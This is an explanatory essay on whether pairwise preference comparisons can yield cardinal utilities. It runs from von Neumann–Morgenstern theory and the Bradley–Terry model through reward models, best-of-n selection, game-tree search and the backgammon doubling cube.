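# Cardinal value from pairwise comparisons for decisions under risk

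## Rankings, magnitudes and lotteries

Decision theory often assigns numbers to outcomes. These numbers at least show the order in which someone prefers the outcomes, and may also show how much better one outcome is than another. The order is enough to choose the best of several certain outcomes. Under risk, where an option may lead to any of several outcomes, the standard rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the products, and choose the option with the highest total. That total depends on the distances between the values, which a ranking does not provide.

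This is now a practical issue in artificial intelligence. Developers teach language models what people want largely through pairwise comparisons. Each comparison records which of two answers someone preferred, but not by how much. Developers fit a numerical score to many of these comparisons, then average it as if differences in score measured strength of preference.

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes, A, B and C, from best to worst. The person can have B for sure, or can toss a fair coin and get A on heads and C on tails. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the toss is worth half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5, so the person should take B. If they are worth 1, 0.3 and 0, the ranking is the same and the toss is still worth 0.5, but now the person should toss the coin.

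If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth p, and B is the better choice exactly when its value is above p. The ranking shows only that B's value is between 0 and 1, so an adviser who knows only the ranking cannot tell whether B or the gamble is better for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

Decision theorists call such an option a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

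### Ordinal and cardinal value

We can define ordinal and cardinal value most cleanly by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. With ordinal value, only the order matters, so any monotone transformation (a change that keeps the order) gives an equally good set of numbers. For example, (1, 0.7, 0), (1, 0.3, 0) and (1000, 2, −5) are ordinally the same. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist whenever a person can compare every pair and the comparisons never form a cycle.

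Averaging ordinal values is an unreliable way to compare lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a case with two even-chance lotteries, one over outcomes with ordinal values 2 and 4, the other over outcomes with values 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second lottery now looks better even though nobody's preferences have changed.

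Cardinal value is more demanding because the ratios of differences between values are meaningful. The only permitted change is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different zeros and units, but a temperature halfway between two others on one scale is also halfway between them on the other. Multiplying the values (1, 0.7, 0) by 10 and adding 20 gives (30, 27, 20). B is still seven tenths of the way from C to A, and its value of 27 is still higher than the coin toss's, which is now 25.

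This holds for lotteries of any size. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, multiplying all values by a > 0 and adding b turns an expected utility of E into aE + b. The same change applies to every lottery, so their order stays the same. A change that only preserves the order of the outcomes can reorder the lotteries. For example, squaring turns (1, 0.7, 0) into (1, 0.49, 0), which keeps the outcomes in order but puts the coin toss, at 0.5, ahead of B, at 0.49.

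Cardinal value has an arbitrary zero, so one gap between outcomes can be twice as large as another, but it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. Comparing different people's scales also requires further assumptions, which matters for any dataset that pools many people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people may agree on every choice between lotteries over three holidays, even though one is thrilled by the best holiday and the other finds it only the least bad.

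### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed deriving a scale with meaningful distances from a person's preferences between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the version that economists now use in a 1944 book on game theory. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries, with no numbers attached, and gave four conditions, or axioms, under which those preferences fit the rule of maximising expected utility.

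Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity requires that someone who likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, also likes the first at least as much as the third. Continuity requires that if the person ranks B between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble on A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Independence requires that if the person likes one lottery at least as much as another, this preference still holds when each is replaced with a coin toss between that lottery and the same third prize.

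All four axioms can be disputed. Many people feel that ten dollars is not worth any risk of death, however small, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has a longer record of problems, because people's actual choices violate it in known ways. Those violations bear on whether any scale of this kind predicts what people will do.

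The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility under u is higher. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation. The theorem also assumes that the person has preferences over every mixture of lotteries, and treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

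The proof, in outline, also shows how to find u. The best outcome has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0. For any outcome in between, by continuity, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's value is p. By independence, each prize in a lottery can be replaced with its matching gamble, and the result is a gamble on only the best and worst outcomes that the person finds as good as the original lottery. If A is the best outcome, C is the worst and B has the value 0.7, a lottery with a 20% chance of A, 50% of B and 30% of C is as good to the person as a gamble with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C, because the 50% chance of B adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the chance of A. That 0.55 is the lottery's expected utility. Between two gambles on the best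 and worst outcomes, the person prefers the one with the greater chance of the best, so ranking lotteries by preference gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

Only two numbers in the construction were arbitrary, the 1 and the 0 at the ends of the scale. If they had been 5 and 1, every other value would have changed to match. This is what "up to positive affine transformation" means.

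Von Neumann and Morgenstern in effect defined utility, u, as the quantity whose average a person's choices maximise. This definition leaves open whether u also measures strength of preference, meaning how much more a person wants one sure outcome than another, apart from any attitude to risk. Someone may assign B a utility of 0.7 because B is nearly as good as A, or because they dislike gambling. The reason makes no difference for predicting or guiding choices between lotteries.

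### Placing B on the scale

The standard gamble is a practical version of the step in the proof that finds a value for a middling outcome. An interviewer offers a person a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble on a better and a worse one, and looks for the probability at which the person finds the two options equally attractive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

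Suppose B is worth 0.7 to someone who satisfies the axioms and makes no mistakes. An interviewer can approximate this value without asking them to name a probability, by asking only "B, or the gamble?" and each time setting the chance of A at the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Chance of A in the gamble | The person takes | B's value must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | the gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
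| 0.625 | B | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | B | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | the gamble | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow B's value to within a thousandth of the distance from C to A. The first question was the choice that began the example, and its answer distinguishes the person who values B at 0.7 from the one who values it at 0.3.

Each of these answers is only a yes or no, as ordinal in form as "I prefer A to B", but together they yield a cardinal scale because the probabilities in the table's questions supply the distances between outcomes. If the same interviewer offered only sure outcomes, there would be three pairs, and the person would choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Someone who puts B at 0.3 would give the same three answers, as would someone who puts it at 0.999. If the comparisons are noiseless, meaning that the better option wins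 every time, asking again adds nothing. A dataset of yes-or-no answers can therefore contain more than a ranking, depending on which options people compared.

Researchers who design such interviews use this fact. Each choice between two lotteries gives an inequality between two weighted sums of unknown values, and consistent answers narrow the set of utility functions that could explain them. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) starts with a set of candidate functions that fit the interviewer's prior knowledge, and every query is then a pair of lotteries. Earlier methods mostly used lotteries with one or two prizes, as in the table.

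When people face the same risky choice again, they give the same answer only about 75 to 85% of the time on average, according to research cited by Chen and Liu (2026) in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. Chen and Liu treat each choice as a comparison of the two lotteries' expected utilities, each disturbed by a random error, and look for the utility function that makes the observed choices most probable. They set its value to 0 for the smallest prize and 1 for the largest, and require it to rise with the size of the prize, to flatten as it rises (which represents risk aversion) and never to climb too steeply. They prove that the estimate converges to the true function as answers accumulate, provided the interviewer asks about suitable lotteries. Their numerical tests use a simulated decision-maker, so the result shows what yes-or-no answers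 can reveal if a person maximises expected utility apart from random error, but not whether people actually do so.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The comparisons behind AI systems seldom involve lotteries. Usually a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. To turn these choices into numbers, developers mostly use a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate what he called playing strengths, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put it in its standard form in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

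The model gives each item a positive strength s, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's share of the two strengths together:

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

It is usually more convenient to work with a score r that can take any value, positive or negative, and to set s equal to e raised to the power r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(i) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

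The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equivalently, the log-odds of i beating j equal r(i) − r(j). Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

Adding a constant c to every score does not change the model's predictions. It multiplies each strength e^r by e^c, which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator. In the second form, c cancels directly, since (r(i) + c) − (r(j) + c) = r(i) − r(j). Scores of 102 and 101 therefore give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Statisticians say the scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the constant. By convention, they make the scores sum to zero or set one item's score to zero.

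Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. Doubling them turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2, which raises the predicted share of wins from 73% to 88%. The scores therefore have a definite unit, although their zero is arbitrary. The unit comes from the assumed link between a lead in score and a choice frequency, which is the share of repeated comparisons of one pair that an option wins. The most contested point in the subject is whether distances obtained from choice frequencies measure how much better one outcome is than another.

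Chen and Liu use the same logistic formula for their lotteries. It follows from the random errors they assume, and expected utilities, divided by the typical size of the errors, replace the scores. In their data, the stated probabilities tie the distances to risk, whereas in comparisons of sure outcomes only the pattern of people's inconsistency does so.

To fit the scores, one chooses them so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, writes the quantity to be made small, the loss, for a single comparison as

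loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function and "chosen" and "rejected" are the answers that the person preferred and passed over. If the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69, and if the model puts the chosen answer behind by 2 it is 2.13. Only the difference enters, so the added constant cancels here too.

An item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, as Fang and colleagues note, because raising its score always makes the record more probable. If the data are noiseless, so that A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the loss keeps shrinking towards zero as the three scores move apart. This happens whether we scale up (1, 0.7, 0) or (1, 0.3, 0), so the fit never determines B's position between A and C. Any information about distance in such scores has to come from comparisons that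 the usual loser wins, or from the model's assumptions.

A reward model applies this method to text. Developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it gives one number for a question together with an answer, and train it with the loss above on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust another language model towards answers that score highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this the standard approach. Some developers have annotators rate on a scale how much better one answer is, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

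Lotteries return at the second stage. A language model can give different answers to the same question, each with some probability, so it is a lottery over answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write the training objective as the average learned score under those probabilities. Lambert says that practitioners use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a single numerical reward, but that its conditions hardly hold for the preferences in question. The theorem also starts from preferences between lotteries, whereas the annotators compared individual answers.

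Now suppose A, B and C are a brilliant, a decent and a harmful answer to a user's question. One version of a language model always gives the decent answer, while another gives the brilliant answer half the time and the harmful one the other half. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, training favours the first version when the reward model scores B at 0.7 and the second when it scores B at 0.3. Annotators who never err would rank the three answers the same way in both cases.

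## The case that a ranking is enough

Many decisions require only a ranking of the options, without the distances between them. A chess program can search through enormous numbers of positions using only their order. A ranking is also enough for a common way to get better answers from a language model, generating several and keeping the best.

For sure options the proof is short. Let u be any set of numbers that ranks the options correctly, and let f be a strictly increasing function, so that f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y. If option a has the highest u, then u(a) ≥ u(b) for every other option b. It follows that f(u(a)) ≥ f(u(b)) for every b, so a also has the highest f(u). An option that was not the best has some rival above it, and that rival stays above it. In symbols,

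max f(u) = f(max u)

and the same argument with the signs reversed gives min f(u) = f(min u).

### Looking ahead in a game

In chess, the result of a move depends on the opponent's reply. Minimax search, the standard method for such games, assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, assigns values to the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the lowest value among the positions that can follow it if the opponent is to move, and the highest if the program is.

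Suppose we replace the value v of every end position with f(v), where f is strictly increasing. Then the value of every position in the tree changes from V to f(V), which we can prove by induction from the ends upwards. The claim is true at the ends by construction. Now take any other position and suppose the claim holds for all the positions that can follow it. If the program is to move, the new value is the maximum of the f(V)s, which equals f of the maximum. If the opponent is to move, the same holds with the minimum. The claim therefore holds throughout the tree, so the order of the program's options at the top is unchanged and it makes the same move.

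The table shows a worked example for a tree with three moves and two replies to each. The new values come from an increasing but very uneven function that maps 2, 3, 5, 6, 12 and 14 to −1000, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 900.

| Program's move | Values after each reply | Worst | New values | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 12 | 3 | 0, 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 5, 6 | 5 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Right | 2, 14 | 2 | −1000, 900 | −1000 |

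The program plays Middle either way. Its value changes from 5 to 1, which is f(5).

Practical programs save time with alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. After examining Left and Middle, the program has found a move that guarantees 5. If the first reply it examines under Right leads to 2, it can skip the second reply, because the opponent can already limit Right to 2. With the new values, the program compares −1000 with 1 instead of 2 with 5, and skips the same branch.

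A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is. *Adversarial Search II*, a set of course slides from Oregon State University, describes the function's output as an estimate of the game's expected utility from that position. But the slides also note that any monotone transformation of the evaluation function preserves the program's behaviour, so multiplying every score by ten would not change its moves.

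### Learning backgammon from recorded moves

If only the order matters, a program should be able to learn it from comparisons. Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried this with backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988). An earlier neural network had learned to score moves from scores supplied by an expert. Tesauro objected that experts do not think in absolute scores, and that scoring every move, good or bad, takes too long. Recording an expert's play is easier, and each recorded move shows that the expert preferred the resulting position to every other position the dice roll allowed, typically about 20.

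The new network took two positions as input and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. To choose among n moves, it could go through the list once and compare each resulting position with the best so far, rather than compare every pair.

A network like this could rank a above b, b above c and c above a, or its choice could depend on the order in which the two positions were entered. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two halves, one for each position. The halves had identical weights up to the last layer, and equal and opposite weights from there to the output. Each half therefore reduced its position to a single number, and the output depended on the difference between the two numbers. Swapping the positions reversed the output exactly, and cycles were impossible because numbers always have a consistent order. Reward models trained on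 chosen and rejected answers have the same structure.

Tesauro trained the networks on 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of test positions, the comparison network chose the expert's move 65% of the time, against 58% for the score-trained network, and it had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. In four specialised categories, the changes ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six. A full program built from the comparison networks won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, the best commercial program of the time, while the older networks had won 59% of 500. Against Tesauro it won 42% of 400 games, up from 35% of 100, though a sample of 100 games has a standard error of about five points. The new networks also used a different description of the board, so the improvement may not all come from training on comparisons, but giving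 up the expert's scores did no visible harm.

Neurogammon, another of Tesauro's programs that learned from recorded expert games, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad. Tesauro (1989) says in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

A backgammon program can choose moves from a ranking alone, even though the game uses dice. Every position is a lottery over wins and losses, since later rolls help decide the game, but a player who has already rolled is choosing among known positions and will get the chosen one for certain. The expert's moves rank these lotteries as wholes, with future rolls already taken into account. The program therefore doesn't have to calculate a lottery's value from the values of its outcomes unless it looks ahead past the next roll or has to decide whether to raise the stakes with the doubling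 cube.

TD-Gammon, a later program, chose good backgammon moves despite inaccurate estimates of how many points each position was worth. It learned to make these estimates by playing against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that they were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. The positions a player can reach with one roll are similar, so the program misjudged them all by about the same amount and still ranked them correctly. Its first version lost only 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, two of them former world champions.

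### Chess without scores

Tesauro's comparison network still assigned a number to each position. *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) describes a chess program whose search used no numbers for positions.

DeepChess started with a database of 640,000 chess games and discarded the draws. Each training example paired a random position from a game that White won with one from a game that Black won, and the network had to tell which was which. No one had to evaluate the positions, because on average those from games White won are better for White. The 3.9 million positions gave about 6.5 trillion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same pair twice. It was right on 98.0% of pairs from positions held back for testing.

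Ordinary alpha-beta search keeps two numbers, which record the best result each side can already be sure of, but DeepChess keeps two positions instead. When the search reaches a new position, the network compares it with both. If the new position beats the first, it replaces it. If it also beats the second, the program abandons the branch, since the opponent would not have allowed the game to go that way.

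David and colleagues replaced the evaluation function in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, with the network. The original function had more than 100 parameters and had taken nearly ten years to tune. In 100 games against the original Falcon, the new version scored 51.5 to 48.5, even though its comparisons took four times as long as Falcon's evaluations. With four times as much thinking time to make up for this, it won 63.5 to 36.5. It also beat Crafty, a program with a hand-tuned evaluation function, by 59 to 41.

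Unlike Tesauro's method, however, DeepChess does not guarantee consistent preferences. Its upper layers process both positions together, so it could prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Its choice of move might then depend on the order in which the search reached those positions. The proof for minimax assumes a true ranking, which DeepChess only approximates, though the match results suggest that any cycles do little harm to its play.

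### Order consistency in reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, make the same case for reward models. They argue that the purpose of a reward model is to identify good answers, so it only has to put answers in the right order. If r(1) and r(2) are the true values of two answers and r̂(1) and r̂(2) are their learned scores, they require that

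(r̂(1) − r̂(2)) × (r(1) − r(2)) > 0

for any two answers. The product is positive when the two differences have the same sign. They call this property order consistency, and scores that are any strictly increasing function of the true values have it. The Bradley–Terry model aims for more, since its differences in score must also predict how often one answer beats another.

Annotators make mistakes, so their choices do not reveal the true order directly. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the gap in true value is larger. On each pair, the true order then agrees with the annotators at least as often as its reverse does, so no other ordering can be expected to match their choices better. With enough data, a flexible model should therefore learn roughly the right order even if many labels are wrong.

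Their formal bound is much more demanding. It uses three small numbers, δ, ε and κ, with ε below 0.15. Suppose the model agrees with the annotators on at least a fraction 1 − δε of comparisons, and the annotators' chance of being right is at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a fraction κ of comparisons. Then the model gets the true order right with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the model has to match 99.5% of the annotations, and the annotators have to be right about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The bound then guarantees only that the model orders 65% of pairs correctly. A simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. The model can get a pair wrong only if the annotator was wrong or the model doesn't match the annotator, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates, which here is below 6%. For any permitted ε, the bound requires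 annotators who are right more than 90% of the time on most pairs. Sun and colleagues treat error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic, so the bound is of little use for most real datasets.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) also propose a simpler way to train a reward model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Their method ignores the pairing, labels each answer as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. An answer's score is its predicted log-odds of winning against a random opponent. In the full version of the paper, they prove that if the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, this score is never lower than the Bradley–Terry score minus a constant.

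The classifier's score also preserves the order of answers that face the same mix of opponents, because a better answer is more likely to beat each of them. It does not preserve the distances between answers. Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 2 and 6, and their opponents are equally likely to score 0 or 4. Their chances of winning are about 26%, 50% and 94%, which gives classifier scores of −1.05, 0 and 2.74. The second gap is twice the first in Bradley–Terry scores, but 2.6 times the first in classifier scores.

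Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of questions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the "true" values, and simulated annotators made mistakes at rates between 5% and 38%. Each trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers to every test question, and the researchers scored those answers by the true values. The classifiers generally did better, whether they learned from 5,000 comparisons or 40,000, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

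The simulated annotators' errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, yet Bradley–Terry, which is designed to recover distances, often chose worse answers than a method that distorts them. But picking one answer out of 500 depends only on order, so these runs could not show whether distances matter in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues did not test this because training a separate language model for each run would have cost too much.

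### Best-of-n selection

Their test uses best-of-n selection, in which a language model generates n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Once the answers exist, the choice is among sure options, so a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes which answer the user gets.

The same is true of the chances before the model generates anything. Let p be the probability that the model gives a particular answer on one try, and F the probability that it gives an answer with a lower score. If no two different answers have the same score, the chance that best-of-n returns this answer is

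(F + p)ⁿ − Fⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n answers scores higher, and the second is the chance that they all score lower. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and note that the rewards affect it only through F, which depends on their ranking.

Suppose a model gives a brilliant answer 20% of the time, a decent one 60% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the brilliant answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. It returns the decent one about 41% of the time and the harmful one less than 0.2% of the time. These figures are the same whether the decent answer scores 0.7 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that difference decided which version of the model ordinary training would favour.

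The order does have to be right near the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that when the highest-scoring of n answers is selected, about half of the selections at n = 64 come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still select badly. In one of their tests, a reward model scored answers to maths problems without seeing the questions. The share of correct selections peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at n = 256. Such failures were rare in the public datasets they examined, and all occurred in code generation. Stretching or squeezing the scores could not repair them, because that leaves the ranking unchanged.

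The transformation also has to be strictly increasing, which rounding is not, because it can make different values equal. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored rewards in a low-precision number format, so only 6% to 40% of the reward values for a question's answers were distinct, depending on the set-up. The paper points out that such ties can only lower the expected rank of the answer that best-of-n selects.

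Developers can also use best-of-n to produce new comparisons by pairing the winning answer with another from the same model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that a reward learned from such pairs ranks answers the same way as the original reward, in an idealised case where the rejected answer is an independent draw.

Best-of-n generates n answers for each one it returns, so Amini and colleagues trained a language model to imitate its results in a single try. Monotone transformations of the reward don't change their training objective either. It averages quantities calculated from F, so its scale comes from how often the original model produces worse answers, whereas the usual objective averages the reward itself, alongside a penalty for drifting from the original model.

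### No averaging of values

These results hold only if nothing averages the values themselves. A maximum or minimum returns one of the original numbers, and a transformation that preserves their order doesn't change which one. An average combines several numbers into a new one, so the same transformation can change which average is highest. If a coin toss decided the reply in the game tree above, Right would be the best move under the original values, with an average of 8, and the worst under the new ones, with an average of −50.

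Averages can still matter when the final choice uses only ranks. Ordinary best-of-n fixes n in advance, but a program can instead decide after each answer whether another is worth the wait. Some methods in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* do this by estimating the expected improvement, using reward values as well as ranks. Sun and colleagues chose answers by order alone, but they averaged the true values over many questions to report how much better one method did than another.

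Positive affine transformations are the only increasing functions that always give the same result whether they are applied before or after averaging. They are also exactly the transformations that cardinal value allows.

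## The case that chance and hidden information require magnitudes

A backgammon program that looks ahead past the next roll values a position by averaging over the possible rolls, and the average depends on how far apart the values are. These distances also matter in games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards and do best to make some of their choices at random. In either kind of game, two sets of values that rank the outcomes in the same order can lead to different moves.

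*Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games* (Weld, 2016), a set of University of Washington course slides, compares two moves. One leads to 0 or 40 and the other to 20 or 30, with equal probability in each case. The averages are 20 and 25, so the second move is better. Squaring the four values keeps them in order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the first move is now better.

### Expectiminimax search

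Expectiminimax, which Donald Michie described in 1966, extends minimax search to games with dice or shuffled cards. It adds chance nodes to the tree at points where luck decides what happens next. The players' positions get their values as in minimax, while the value of a chance node is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities.

Positive affine transformations preserve every choice in such a tree, because they carry through averages as well as maxima and minima.

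No other increasing function is safe for every tree. Take any three values x < y < z, and let p be the probability for which

(1 − p)x + pz = y

The program is then indifferent between getting y for certain and a gamble that gives z with probability p and x otherwise. For a function f to preserve this indifference, f(y) must equal (1 − p)f(x) + pf(z), which means f(y) must be the same fraction of the way from f(x) to f(z) as y is from x to z. If this holds for every three values, the graph of f is a straight line. If it fails for some three, applying f makes the program prefer one of the two options, and p can be changed slightly so that the program strictly prefers one option under the original values and the other under f.

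In a particular tree, many other changes are harmless, for example when one move is far better than the rest. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe the general requirement as "twice as big is twice as good". This is slightly too strong, because only the ratios of the gaps between values have to be right.

Chance also makes it harder to skip branches. In ordinary chess, one strong reply is enough to reject a move, because the opponent will choose it. At a coin toss, one bad outcome is not enough, because the other might make up for it. Suppose the program has already found a move worth 7, and one side of a coin toss is worth 2. If no position is worth more than 10, the toss is worth at most 6, the average of 2 and 10, and the program can ignore the other side. If some positions are worth 100, it has to evaluate the other side too.

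Expectiminimax is still the basis of the best search methods for games of chance. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2027) adapts it to concentrate on the most promising line of play. At each chance node, the adapted search follows only one randomly drawn outcome further, but it still values the node by the weighted average over every outcome.

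They compared several methods on eight games, including backgammon, with 14,400 matches for each method and 10 seconds per move. The opponent always used standard expectiminimax. Scores ranged from −100 for losing every match to 100 for winning every match. The new method averaged 6.8. The best version of Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many sampled lines of play, scored −6.8. A version that evaluated positions only by random play, without a learned evaluation function, scored −56 overall and −94 in backgammon.

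Cohen-Solal and Cazenave did not test how much error each method tolerates by distorting the evaluation functions, but they did take care to preserve the relative distances between values. Some of the rival methods need values between 0 and 1, so the researchers subtracted the lowest value seen in practice and divided by the range. This is a positive affine transformation, except that it cuts off rare extremes.

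### The doubling cube

Backgammon also has a decision that requires magnitudes even without any search. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, which the players track with a special die called the doubling cube. The opponent can accept and play on for twice as much, or give up and lose the current stake.

Suppose the stake is one point and the opponent would win with probability p. Giving up is worth −1. Accepting is worth

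2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

which is more than −1 exactly when p is above 1/4. This calculation leaves out wins that count double or triple, and the right to make the next double, which passes to the player who accepts. Both shift the threshold, but there is still a threshold.

A ranking of positions does not show which have a winning probability above 25%. Squaring every probability preserves the ranking but turns 0.4 into 0.16. A program that treated 0.16 as the winning probability would give up and lose one point, although accepting would lose only 0.4 points on average.

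TD-Gammon's errors of a tenth of a point matter more when a program compares one position with a fixed threshold than when it chooses between moves, where similar positions had similar errors that tended to cancel. At a stake of one point, a tenth of a point is five percentage points of winning probability, so a position with a 22% chance of winning could look like one with 27%.

The rules of the game determine what the outcomes are worth. If a game can only end in a win or a loss, any two numbers that put the win higher are a positive affine transformation of 1 and 0. We can therefore use a position's winning probability as its expected value, without deciding how much better winning is than losing. Doubling adds outcomes of different sizes, but the points fix the distances between them. The brilliant, decent and harmful answers are three outcomes without a scoring system, so the distances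 between them have to come from another source.

### Comparing outcomes and comparing actions

In many reinforcement learning tasks, developers have no scoring system that captures what people want, so they try to learn rewards from comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that noiseless comparisons of outcomes can fail to reveal the best action, no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

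In their counterexample, a program chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either a positive reward or −10, with equal probability.

| Reward for winning | Average for the risky action | Average for the safe action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 | Risky |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0 | Safe |

Annotators see recordings of what happened and say which they prefer. Developers usually assume that this preference depends on the total reward in each recording. Under this assumption, an annotator who never errs prefers winning the gamble to playing safe, and playing safe to losing the gamble. These answers are the same for a winning reward of 11, 9 or any other positive number, so a learning method could infer a reward of 9 when the true reward is 11 and choose the wrong action.

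This is another form of the earlier choice between B and a coin toss. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, the safe outcome is at about 0.48 if winning pays 11 and at about 0.53 if it pays 9. The coin toss is at 0.5 in both cases. But the proof assumes noiseless comparisons, and annotators who make mistakes may reveal more by how often they make them.

Knox and colleagues propose that annotators' preferences depend instead on regret, which measures how much worse an action is, on average, than the best one available. If winning is worth 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. An annotator who judges by regret therefore prefers both recordings of the risky action, including the one where it lost, to the recording of the safe action. If winning is worth 9, the annotator prefers the recording of the safe action to both recordings of the risky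 one.

Such an annotator compares the two actions by all their possible results and ignores how the gamble turned out. Each answer is in effect a preference between lotteries, the kind of preference the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from. Knox and colleagues make this connection and also prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine the best course of action in the task, even if the comparisons are noiseless.

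That guarantee holds only for the task in which people made the comparisons, because a single lottery gives only an inequality. Here the annotator's answers show that winning is worth more than 10, but they would be the same whether it were worth 11 or 1,000. If the chance of winning later fell from 50% to 30%, the risky action would be worth −3.7 in the first case and 293 in the second. Finding the distance between outcomes requires comparisons at many probabilities, as in a standard gamble.

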